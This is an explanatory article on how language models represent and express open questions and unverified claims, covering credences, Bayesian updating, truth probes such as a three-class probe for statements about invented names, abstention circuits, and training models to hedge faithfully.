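# How language models represent open questions and reason from unverified claims

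## Belief, suspended judgement, supposition and update

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its training data end at some date, so it depends on tools, such as web search, and on what the user types for anything later. Models therefore often receive unverified claims, which they cannot confirm from their training or their tools. Researchers now run experiments on how models handle such claims, and they take most of their vocabulary from probability theory and the philosophy of human belief.

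Suppose a user tells a model with no search tool that regulators withdrew her blood-pressure drug this week, and asks what she should do. The model may believe her and treat the drug as withdrawn from then on. It may reject the claim and tell her that the drug is still on sale. It may leave the question open, say that it cannot confirm the news, and give advice that holds either way, such as calling her pharmacist and not simply stopping the tablets. Or it may reason as if the claim were true, working out what a patient should do after a withdrawal, without accepting that one has happened.

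Belief and supposition can be hard to tell apart in a single answer. If a user says her drug has been withdrawn from sale, a model that believes her and a model that merely goes along with her may write the same paragraph about alternatives. The difference appears later, if at all. If she asks ten messages later which drugs of this type are on sale, the model that believed her may leave her drug off the list while the other includes it.

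### Credence, conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1. On the standard view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes before discussing alternatives, rational credences obey the rules of probability. A claim that must be true gets a credence of 1, and an impossible one gets 0. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Credences that follow these rules are called coherent.

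The conditional probability of a claim P given another claim x is

Pr(P | x) = Pr(P and x) / Pr(x),

provided that Pr(x) is above zero. It is the share of the x-possibilities in which P also holds. Let P be the claim that the user will need a new prescription this month, and x the claim that regulators withdrew her drug. Someone might have a credence of 0.05 in P and yet put Pr(P | x) at 0.9. If she supposes x, granting it for a moment to see what follows, she will answer 0.9 while the supposition lasts and still hold 0.05 afterwards. If she learns x, and nothing else, the standard rule of updating (conditionalisation) requires that 0.9 become her actual credence. One number thus describes both the hypothetical update and the real one, at least for this kind of supposition.

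The model in the example has not learned that regulators withdrew the drug, though. It has learned that a user says so, and Bayes' theorem gives the weight of that. Write W for the withdrawal and u for the user's statement:

Pr(W | u) = Pr(u | W) Pr(W) / [Pr(u | W) Pr(W) + Pr(u | not W) Pr(not W)].

Suppose a model's credence that a drug has been withdrawn is 0.01 before the user writes anything. Suppose also that 20% of users whose drug has been withdrawn mention it, while 0.2% of users whose drug is still on sale report a withdrawal because they have mixed up two brands or believed a rumour. In 10,000 such conversations, 100 real withdrawals produce 20 true reports, and the other 9,900 cases produce about 20 false ones. About half of the reports are true, so a report should raise the credence from 0.01 to about 0.5. If false reports were ten times as common, it should raise the credence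 only to about 0.09. The size of the update therefore depends largely on how often people report withdrawals that haven't happened, which the model also has to estimate.

### A credence of 0.5 and having no view

Having a credence of 0.5 in a claim is different from having no view on it, and coins show the difference most clearly. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) uses two cases from a long debate in epistemology. In the first, you know only that a coin is fair. In the second, you know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Everyone agrees on a credence of 0.5 in heads for the fair coin. Many people would also say 0.5 for the mystery coin, because no bias is more likely than any other and the possible chances average out at a half.

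The philosopher James M. Joyce thinks this answer is a mistake, because a person who settles on 0.5 for the mystery coin behaves as if she had some reason to exclude the other chances when she has none. He thinks the evidence requires an imprecise credence, a set of probability functions that includes one for every value from 0.05 to 0.95. Schoenfield replies on behalf of those who hold that rational belief is fundamentally the pursuit of accuracy. If a numerical measure of accuracy meets a few plausible conditions, then for any imprecise state about heads and tails, some precise credence does at least as well whichever way the coin lands. Accuracy alone can therefore hardly require anyone to be imprecise.

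The dispute remains open, but the coins differ however it is settled. If each coin lands heads ten times in a row, the credence in an eleventh head stays at 0.5 for the coin known to be fair. For the mystery coin, it should rise to about 0.87 for someone who began by spreading her credence evenly over the possible chances. Both credences started at 0.5 but rested on very different amounts of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this amount the weight of evidence and distinguishes it from the balance, which is how far the evidence favours one side. A single reading of 0.5 gives only the balance.

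Someone who suspends judgement on a claim neither believes nor disbelieves it, but Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that lacking both beliefs is not enough. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement on it. Nor had most of her readers suspended judgement on whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967 before she brought it up. Having considered the question is not enough either. Someone might start to wonder about a claim, get called away by the plumber, and never think about it again. He has considered the claim and believes neither it nor its negation, but he has stopped thinking about it without suspending judgement.

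Friedman concludes that suspending judgement is an attitude, one that expresses or amounts to being undecided. On this view, an agnostic about God has a roughly neutral opinion on the matter. Someone can lean towards yes and still be undecided, so suspension does not require a credence of exactly 0.5. The argument implies that experimenters need positive evidence of indecision to show that a language model has suspended judgement, because a model that gives no sign of treating a claim as true or as false may instead have nothing that corresponds to a view.

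### Kinds of open question

A question can be open because the model lacks an answer that some people have. In the drug example, regulators know whether they withdrew the drug, and one search would settle the matter. Nobody can yet answer some other questions, such as who will win an election next year or whether an unproved and unrefuted mathematical conjecture is true. Not knowing these answers is not a defect in the model, and a search would return only people's guesses. The conjecture already has an answer, which a proof would reveal, but the election has not happened yet.

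Fiction raises a separate difficulty. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in the stories but false as a claim about Victorian London, so whether it is true depends on which the speaker means. The stories don't mention Holmes's blood group, and no further research could establish it.

A claim can also be about something that does not exist. If someone makes up a drug name and states that regulators withdrew the drug in 2019, one tradition in logic counts the statement as false, because there is no such drug, and another counts it as neither true nor false. On either view, anyone who knows the name is invented would be wrong to suspend judgement. Friedman makes the point with vague cases. A person who thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether Rick is tall is not agnostic about his height, because she rejects the question rather than waiting for an answer.

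A model, however, may be unable to distinguish a question about something real but unfamiliar from a question about something that does not exist. A made-up drug name and the name of a real drug launched after the model's training data end are both absent from that data. Suspended judgement is appropriate for a question about the real drug, while a question about the invented one calls for doubt that the drug exists.

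### Three ways to measure a model's credence

Experimenters can try to measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number, reading the probabilities it uses to generate words, or looking inside the network. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine all three methods and find none of them secure.

A verbalised probability is the number a model gives in its answer. It is easy to obtain, and it applies to the claim itself rather than to a particular wording of it. But a model generates an answer by repeatedly assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary and drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. The stated 75% is therefore one of several figures the model could have produced, and Keeling and Street conclude that we can't rely on any single report to match a credence.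 Asking repeatedly shows the spread of figures, which helps somewhat, but it doesn't rule out imitation. A model may have learned from human writing how a well-informed person talks about such a claim, and may reproduce that talk without any matching state of its own.

Token probabilities seem to avoid the randomness of sampling, since one can read them before a token is sampled. The experimenter asks "Did regulators withdraw the drug?" and takes the probability of "Yes" as the model's credence. Keeling and Street consider a series of repairs to this proposal. "Yes" has synonyms, such as "sure" and "absolutely", so one should add their probabilities. Irrelevant words always get some probability, so one should divide the total for yes by the total for yes and no together. But this calculation leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express attitudes to the claim as much as "Yes"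 does. Nobody has a rule for combining a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". This problem is serious for open questions, because a model that is about to write "I can't confirm that" puts most of its probability on the opening of that sentence. A yes-or-no ratio excludes that probability, so the credence is based on the little that remains.

The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, T, which controls how evenly they are spread across tokens. The network gives each token k a raw score x_k, and the token's probability is exp(x_k/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "No" 0.30 when T is 1. With the same scores, "Yes" gets 0.84 at T = 0.5 and 0.60 at T = 2. Keeling and Street accept that T = 1, the usual value in training, is a principled choice. A change of wording that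 keeps the meaning can also change the probabilities, but no wording stands out as the right one.

A more basic objection is that the probability of a word is not the probability of an event. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, make the case with a coin biased towards heads. Say that its chance of heads is 0.6. Three reasonable requests to a model then have three different ideal outcomes:

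- If the model continues a story in which someone tosses the coin, "heads" should come up as often as it does in comparable human writing, and people may write "heads" more often than coins land that way.
- If the user asks for a prediction, the model should answer "heads" every time. That is right in 60% of tosses, whereas answering "heads" in 60% of cases and "tails" in the rest is right in only 52%.
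- If the user asks for the chance of heads, the model should write 0.6.

The chance of heads appears only in the last case, and there it is in the text, not in the token probabilities. Text is also a skewed record of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Different wordings of the same event also split its probability, so "heads" loses some to "the coin landed on heads".

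They conclude that researchers who call a model overconfident because the token probability of its answer exceeds its rate of being right are comparing two quantities that were never meant to agree. This seems correct as an argument against assuming that the two agree, but it does not show that token probabilities carry no information about what a model takes to be likely. Experiments are needed to find out how much they carry. Wagner and Abend prefer stated probabilities because nothing in principle stops a model from stating the right one, though they grant that current models often state poor ones. Their preference is compatible with Keeling and Street's doubts because the number serves different purposes in the two papers, and a stated 0.6 can be an excellent estimate for the coin while being weak evidence about the state of the model that produced it.

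The remaining method uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a sentence, instead of its answers. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as truth from these activations. Probes can sort true sentences from false ones better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street do not think this amounts to belief. A probe would work just as well if the model had something like desires about the claims it processed and these happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might be a plain yes or no, with no degree of confidence.

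### Whether there are beliefs to measure

All of this assumes that a model has credences, or degrees of belief. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to a model mean literally that it has internal states that help cause its behaviour, as a person's degrees of belief do. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that such states exist.

Interpretationism instead holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if, and only if, assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. No particular inner mechanism is necessary. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies this standard by inferring one hidden degree of belief from a model's answers to some prompts and using it to predict the model's answers to others. The predictions were good for the most capable models and much worse for weak ones.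 In the capable models, a single stated probability was also a good measure of the hidden degree of belief.

Some critics of the view object that models are incoherent: they give contradictory answers when the framing changes, act against the probabilities they have stated, and break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do all of this too, so the question is how much coherence remains. A second objection applies even if prediction is perfect. A single number can encode any behaviour if there is enough freedom in how it maps to behaviour, so Smolin and Wilder's test allows only simple links between belief and action, such as being more willing to bet on an event as the credence in it rises. A sceptic can also accept every result and still deny that the thing predicted is a belief.

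Interpretationists also have to say what holds the belief. All users share the model, meaning the trained network with its fixed weights. An instance is that network together with the text of one conversation. When the user in the example reports that regulators withdrew her drug, the weights do not change, so if anything comes to believe her, it is the instance she is talking to. A second user who asks about the same drug a minute later is talking to a different instance, which does not have her report.

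## How a model represents what is neither true nor false for it

A probe lets researchers look for a model's representation of an open question without asking the model anything. To train a probe for truth, they feed the model many sentences they know to be true or false, record its activations at one layer, and look for a pattern that separates the true sentences from the false ones.

The simplest version is the mean-difference probe. It averages the activations of the true sentences, averages those of the false ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as the direction of truth, θ. A new sentence with activations h then gets the score

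s = h · θ + β,

where the constant β puts zero halfway between the two groups. A positive score counts as true and a negative one as false. Some researchers convert the score into a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a credence but is only a rescaled distance from the boundary.

A probe of this kind classifies every statement as either true or false. It does so even for "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", a statement about a city and a country that researchers made up. A score close to zero could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at telling such sentences apart, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*.

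One attempt to fix two-class probes allowed them to leave sentences unclassified. The method, conformal prediction, uses a separate set of labelled sentences to work out which labels are compatible with a given score, so that the right label is among them at least 90% of the time. A sentence compatible with both labels, or with none, counts as neither true nor false. The method mostly failed on sentences about invented cities. One two-class probe classified all of them as false in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and 98% of them as true in the chat version of the same model. The sentences were identical in both tests, so how a probe classifies a sentence about an invented city such as Norminsk seems to depend on where each network represents unfamiliar material.

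### Truth relative to what a model knows

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace such failures to three assumptions. First, most probes treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of a single line, so they classify any statement that doesn't look true as false. Second, most are trained on labels based on real-world facts. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it is neither true nor false for a model that never saw the name Bissau in training. A probe trained on factual labels still learns to classify that model's activations for the sentence as false. Third, most probes read only the last token of a sentence, often the full stop, although the relevant signal may appear earlier and fade.

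Their alternative defines truth relative to K, the information that a model retained from training. A statement φ is

- true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
- false for the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ,
- neither if P(φ | K) < ζ and P(not φ | K) < ξ,

where ζ and ξ are thresholds above 0 and no higher than 1.

What researchers would look for depends on what P is. If P is a coherent credence, P(not φ | K) equals 1 − P(φ | K). With both thresholds at 0.9, a statement is neither true nor false for the model whenever the credence in it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. (The thresholds must add up to more than 1, or some statements would be both true and false.) The claim that a fair coin will land heads would then be neither, and so would every claim that the model treats as merely likely. All three classes would also fit on a single line, with the statements that are neither true nor false in the middle.

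If P instead measures how much support K gives a claim, the values for a claim and its negation can both be low, as they should be for Norminsk. P is then closer to the weight of evidence than to its balance, and a single line from false to true cannot represent it. This second reading better fits Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's description of insufficient support for a claim and for its negation. But their experiments use statements about invented things to stand in for whatever a model could not have learned, and do not estimate P or set the thresholds.

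### The datasets and the three-class probe

The true and false statements come from a geographical database, a drug database and a dictionary. Each dataset mixes affirmative and negated sentences, so that the word "not" does not indicate whether a sentence is true.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | A Neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
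| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names by counting which short letter sequences follow which in real names and generating new names with the same frequencies. Of 500 invented city names, 310 remained after a check against the geographical database and 219 after a further check with Google Search. They then paired each invented city at random with an invented country. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) reuse these statements under the name "Synthetic" in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* and give the one about Norminsk as an example.

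The three-class probe is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It treats a statement as a bag of tokens, only a few of which are likely to carry the signal. In the Norminsk statement, the words up to "located in" do not yet make a claim, so the signal should appear at "Jamoates". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one probe to pick out true statements from all others, one for false statements and one for Neither statements. For the Neither probe, the training has three stages:

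1. Neither statements are positive bags, and true and false statements are negative ones. A support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, tries to put every token of a negative bag on the negative side. It assumes only one positive token in each positive bag. If the Norminsk statement has 12 tokens, one at +1 and eleven at −1 average −10/12, so the average score of its tokens need only reach about −0.83.
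2. The fitted boundary gives every token in the positive bags a score. The highest-scoring tokens become positive examples, provided that they belong to the part that completes the claim. A piece of "Jamoates" can qualify, but "Norminsk" cannot, however high it scores. All other tokens become negative examples.
3. An ordinary support vector machine, trained on single tokens with these new labels, supplies the final direction.

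A further step turns the scores of the three probes into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose the Norminsk statement gets 0.02 for true, 0.03 for false and 0.95 for neither. Conformal prediction now measures how badly each label fits:

misfit = [1 − (probability of the label − highest probability among the other labels)] / 2.

The misfit is 0.04 for "neither" and 0.965 for "true". The probe keeps a label if more than about 10% of the held-out statements fit their own correct labels at least as badly as this statement fits that label. If "neither" is the only label kept, the probe returns it. If the probe keeps several labels or none, it abstains. "Neither" is therefore a definite classification, like "true" and "false", and is distinct from an abstention.

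### Results by model and domain

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured its success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The average coefficient across the models, with every test statement counted, was 0.96 for cities, 0.87 for words and 0.79 for drugs.

The choice of model mattered less than the domain. With abstentions excluded, scores ranged from 0.98 to 1.00 for cities, from 0.83 to 0.88 for drugs and from 0.83 to 0.93 for words. The chat version of Gemma-7B scored lowest on both drugs and words. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead prompted the models to pick a label from a list, the scores were far lower, between 0.00 and 0.82 for cities and never above 0.35 for words. The models' activations evidently contain a distinction that their answers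 did not reflect.

A probe trained on one domain also worked in the others, though less well. A probe trained on words scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on drugs, while one trained on cities scored only 0.62 on drugs and 0.63 on words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that the word statements are better training data because they cover more topics.

The directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites. By one measure, they span 1.93 independent dimensions, where exact opposites would span 1 and the maximum is 2. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as two ends of one line, but the training method could explain part of this result, because each probe has to separate its own class from both of the others. If the three classes sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions pointing towards the true corner and the false corner, each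 away from the other two, would be 120 degrees apart, even though a single straight line would still run from false to true.

They also tested whether the direction for truth affects what a model writes. They cut statements short, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations at the last token towards truth or away from it. Then they compared the change in the probability of "Latvia" with the change for random tokens of the same length. With the larger of two shift sizes, the two changes differed significantly in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. For the best two-class probe, the figure was 40. A difference of either sign counted as a success, so these figures do not measure how often the shift made the correct answer likelier. More importantly for open questions, the experiment used only directions for truth, so it gives no evidence that the Neither direction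 affects what models write.

### What the third class captures

The probe correctly classified at least 94% of the Neither statements in every model and domain. It may have detected suspended judgement, but it may equally have detected names that are unfamiliar or refer to nothing.

Unfamiliar names are a strong candidate explanation because of how the datasets were built. Every Neither statement ends in an invented word, no true or false statement does, and the training procedure concentrates on that part of the sentence. The datasets contain no mixed statements, such as "The city of Riga is located in Jamoates", which would show whether one real name changes the result. The drug names have a further problem because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept a real name only if a program for medical text recognised it as a chemical, and an invented one only if the same program did not. That program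 could therefore separate the real drugs from the invented ones perfectly without knowing what any drug treats.

Results for real but obscure drugs support the same conclusion. One of the true statements is that PR-104 treats tumours, and a small model may well have learned nothing about this drug. By the threshold definition, the statement would be neither true nor false for that model. Yet the probe did not classify more than 2% of the statements about real drugs as neither in any model. It did worst on the chat version of Gemma-7B, where it classified 58% of the true drug statements correctly, classified 5% as false and abstained on 35%.

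Missing knowledge about real drugs seems to show up as errors and abstentions, partly because every statement about a real drug had a true or false label in training, whether or not the model had learned the fact. The three-class probe therefore still relies on labels taken from the world, which is one of the assumptions that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise. They acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation as a substitute for unknown or ambiguous facts.

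Other statements would distinguish between the possible explanations. Dies and colleagues provide statements with familiar names from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They label these Neither too, because they are interested in truth about the real world, and use them to study how beliefs change when a model treats such statements as true. Friedman's example about Charles de Gaulle suggests another kind, in which every name is familiar and real but hardly anyone knows the answer. De Gaulle was in Quebec on the date she used, 24 July 1967, so the table uses an ordinary day in 1933 instead. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that the probe would return neither.

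| Statement | If it detects unfamiliar names | If it detects names that refer to nothing | If it detects suspended judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model takes the names to be real |
| The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | No | Yes | No |
| A statement about a real drug launched after the training data end | Yes | No | Yes |
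| Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 12 October 1933. | No | No | Yes |

### What a dataset of open questions would need

The de Gaulle statement is the most informative of these, because only suspended judgement predicts that it will be represented as neither true nor false. A dataset of such statements would also need settled ones with the same names and the same kind of sentence, such as the true "Charles de Gaulle resigned as president on 28 April 1969" and the false "Charles de Gaulle died on 12 October 1933". Otherwise, a probe could learn that open questions tend to mention the future or trivial details, without detecting anything about the model's own view.

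The labels would also have to match what each model knows. A question that a biographer can answer may be open for a network with 3 billion parameters, so researchers would have to test each model, for instance by asking it the same question many times in different words. They would need to separate these gaps from questions that nobody can answer, and record the date for the latter, because an election or a proof may later answer them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using events from after the training data ends and texts that reflect human uncertainty.

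The set should also include statements about fair coins and dice. If a probe gave the same reading for "this fair coin will land heads" as for the de Gaulle statement, it would be measuring how far the evidence favors one side but not how much evidence there is.

### Signals that change what a model does

Researchers have examined activations on real open questions, though not with a dataset this careful. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three collections. One collection, KUQ, includes general questions with no definitive answer. In the other two, the unanswerable questions come with a text that lacks the information needed to answer them.

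Before a model writes its first token, Nguyen and colleagues compare the raw scores of two candidates: the likeliest token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and the likeliest of all other tokens, which they treat as the start of an answer. The difference is the margin,

Δ = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token.

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the models did next in 97.6% of cases.

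In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But it was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models were set to answer those anyway.

A network's final scores are sums of contributions from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and other sublayers, which process each token separately. To find which of these components matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable setting between off and on. They trained the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to turn every setting on and, separately, off. The components whose settings held under this pressure made up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components. Those favouring an answer tended to be in earlier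 layers than those favouring abstention.

A small classifier trained on the contributions of these components classified answerability correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% when using the sign of the margin. The components therefore carry information that the models did not fully use in their answers.

Interventions then tested whether the components cause abstention or only accompany it. Removing those that favour abstention made models switch from abstaining to answering (17.1%) more often than from answering to abstaining (7.8%). Amplifying them up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. This is the best evidence here that an internal signal related to not knowing affects behaviour. But amplification also raised the share of answerable questions on which models abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%, so it increased their general reluctance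 to answer at least as much as it improved their recognition of questions they could not answer.

Surprisingly, removing the components that favour answering made the models answer even more often. This is because the method classifies components as favouring answering if they push towards an answer more strongly when a question is answerable than when it is not, so removing them takes away much of the difference between the two cases. The margin's ability to rank the questions fell by 17 percentage points, compared with about 7 when Nguyen and colleagues removed the same number of components at random. This result bears more directly on knowing and not knowing, because it concerns the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions and not just the readiness to answer.

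The signal may still have several sources. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found circuits for recognising familiar people and things, and traced some made-up answers to misfires of these circuits. Such a circuit could account for abstention about Norminsk, but not about de Gaulle's walk, where the name is famous and only the fact is missing. The commit-abstain experiments cover a wider range of cases, but they train the dials to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones without distinguishing why a question is unanswerable. A passage that omits a date and a question that nobody can answer both count as reasons to abstain.

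## How a model says that a question is open

A model can leave a question open in several ways, and each of them tells the user something different.

| Response | Example | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "The pharmacy is probably still open." | The evidence favours one answer without settling the matter. |
| Giving a probability | "The chance of rolling a six is one in six." | The model has grounds for a number, and the user can use it. |
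| Abstaining | "I can't tell whether regulators withdrew your drug this week." | Other people have the answer, but the model does not. |
| Saying that nobody knows | "Nobody has proved or refuted this conjecture." | No person or search could supply the answer. |

A model can mislead a user by confusing "I don't know" with "nobody knows." If it tells her that nobody knows whether her drug is still on sale, she may not call her pharmacist, who knows. If it only says "I don't know" about an unsolved conjecture, she may go looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Saying that nobody knows is also risky because it is a claim about everyone, and a proof published after the model's training data ends would make it false.

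### Words for evidence and commitment

*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) uses a map of such expressions from the linguist Kasper Boye. The map covers evidence and commitment. Evidence is how the speaker got her information, whether she saw something herself, heard it from someone or inferred it. Commitment is how strongly she backs the claim, from full support ("I know", "certainly") through partial support ("probably") to neutral support ("may"). On this map, the "must" in "the keys must be in the car" is partial support, and people tend to say this when they have inferred where the keys are rather than seen them.

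A hedge can indicate a claim's source or its likelihood without indicating the other. "Regulators have reportedly withdrawn the drug" marks the claim as hearsay and leaves open how likely it is. "Regulators have probably withdrawn the drug" gives a rough likelihood but no source.

Li and colleagues tested whether models choose the right words in simple stories. In one, someone has hidden a peanut in a black, purple or blue box. If the story rules out the black and purple boxes, the peanut "has to" be in the blue one, but if it rules out only the black box, the peanut "may" be in the blue one. The experiment used 150 stories and eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families.

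Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right word in 51% to 72% of cases, and models with 70 or 72 billion in 80% to 95%. A stricter score counted a story only if the model answered both versions correctly. A model that always answered "has to" would get half of the single questions right but none of the pairs. Qwen2-7B came close to this, with 51.2% of single questions and 2.4% of pairs correct. In all four generations of models, accuracy was higher when the story called for "must" or "has to", so the models claimed too much more often than too little. Adults scored 97% to 100% on a similar task in an earlier study, but Li and colleagues did not test people on their own task.

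Their second experiment asked models to complete first-person statements with "know", "believe" or "doubt". In one story, Amelia moves some corn from a drawer to a bathtub. The expected answers include "I *know* the corn is in the bathtub", "I *doubt* the corn is in the box" and "I *believe* Amelia will look for the corn in the bathtub". Accuracy ranged from 36% to 73%, compared with 33% for guessing, and no model got all eight statements right for more than 5.6% of the stories. Models did much better on statements about facts than on those about what a character would do.

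Some of the expected answers are debatable, though, so the low scores partly reflect the marking. Amelia put the corn in the bathtub herself, so "I know she will look there" seems as natural as "I believe she will look there". And someone who has just watched the corn go into the bathtub knows that it isn't in the box, which is stronger than doubting that it is.

Li and colleagues suggest that a poor grasp of these words may be one reason models express uncertainty badly. The peanut stories support this for the small models. But Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, got 91% of the pairs right, so vocabulary is probably not the main obstacle for larger models.

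### Hedges that match the model's own answers

A model can interpret "may" correctly and still leave it out when it is uncertain. One way to check is to ask it the same question many times. If the answers differ but each one sounds certain, the wording doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. A hedge is faithful if its strength matches how much the answers vary.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, adopt a measure of this from earlier work. For a claim a in an answer, they define

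confidence C(a) = 1 − the share of sampled answers that contradict a,

faithfulness = 1 − |D(a) − C(a)|,

where D(a) is how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model names the same film director in six of ten samples and other people in the remaining four. Its confidence in that director is 0.6. If it states the name flatly, D is 1 and faithfulness is 0.6. If it says "likely", which people take to mean roughly 0.6, faithfulness is close to 1.

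The overall score averages faithfulness within each of ten confidence bands, then averages the ten results with equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages about 0.5 across the bands.

To train models to hedge faithfully, Eikema and colleagues take five steps:

1. They sample ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 factual questions.
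2. They compare each answer with the other nine to estimate the model's confidence in it.
3. They turn this number into a phrase, using psychological research on how people understand such phrases. Values from 0.55 to 0.70 become "likely", for example, and those above 0.90 become "certain".
4. A second language model works the phrase into the answer. In a cheaper version, a template adds it at the end.
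5. They train the original model further on the hedged answers.

At no point does the procedure use the correct answers, so the model learns to report its uncertainty without learning any new facts.

Eikema and colleagues tried this on three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Before training, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, hardly better than if they had always sounded certain. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to 0.55 to 0.59. Training them on answers with the phrases worked in raised the scores to 0.71 to 0.79. The largest model, OLMo2 13B, did almost as well on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

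The hedges are often odd. In the trained OLMo2 13B, 54% of answers to the main test questions contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied in one sample that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did, and in another that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell did. A model that lacks the answer may produce ten different names, each with a confidence near zero and therefore labelled "impossible". Low confidence in each name is reasonable, but "impossible" is far too strong. The user would learn more from "I don't know who directed it", but the training data didn't include that option.

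Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong. Wagner and Abend's biased coin shows a related problem for open questions. The coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, so the best prediction is always "heads". A model that makes this prediction never varies its answer, so the faithful hedge would be "certain" despite the 0.6 chance. Similarly, a model that always names the same favourite in next year's election would sound certain about a question that nobody can answer yet.

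### Stating a claim without believing it

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves can be true at once. The usual explanation is that people who state something without a hedge present themselves as believing it, so the second half contradicts what the first half conveys. Similarly, a model that writes "Regulators withdrew your drug" presents the withdrawal as fact. If it hasn't verified the claim, it can attribute it to the user by writing "You say that regulators withdrew your drug".

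Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Moore's paradox on eleven open models with up to 36 billion parameters and on Claude Haiku 5.5. They told each model that Robin had sincerely said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether the statement made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions. People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order.

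In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. Because she is only repeating the claim, she can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence in the same setting, it rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Most of the models therefore distinguished between asserting a claim and repeating it.

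Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach such judgements by thinking about what Robin would say. They used 12 situations, which differ in Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she is doing:

- In two, her evidence and her belief agree with the facts.
- In three, she has no view, because she has no evidence, conflicting evidence or only a sign that she distrusts.
- In four, the claim is true but she believes it is false, for instance because a feeling outweighs what she saw.
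- In three, she is not making a sincere assertion: she reads aloud, teases a friend or misspeaks.

In the speaker task, a model received a situation and rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things: the claim, its negation, "I don't know whether" it is true, or the Moorean sentence. In the listener task, it received one of these sentences and rated how likely each situation was. By Bayes' theorem, the two sets of ratings should be related:

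Pr(situation | sentence) ∝ Pr(situation) × Pr(sentence | situation).

When the models took the role of speaker, they mostly had Robin say what she believed, even when her evidence went against it. When she had neither evidence nor a belief, none of the models treated the plain claim or the Moorean sentence as something she might say.

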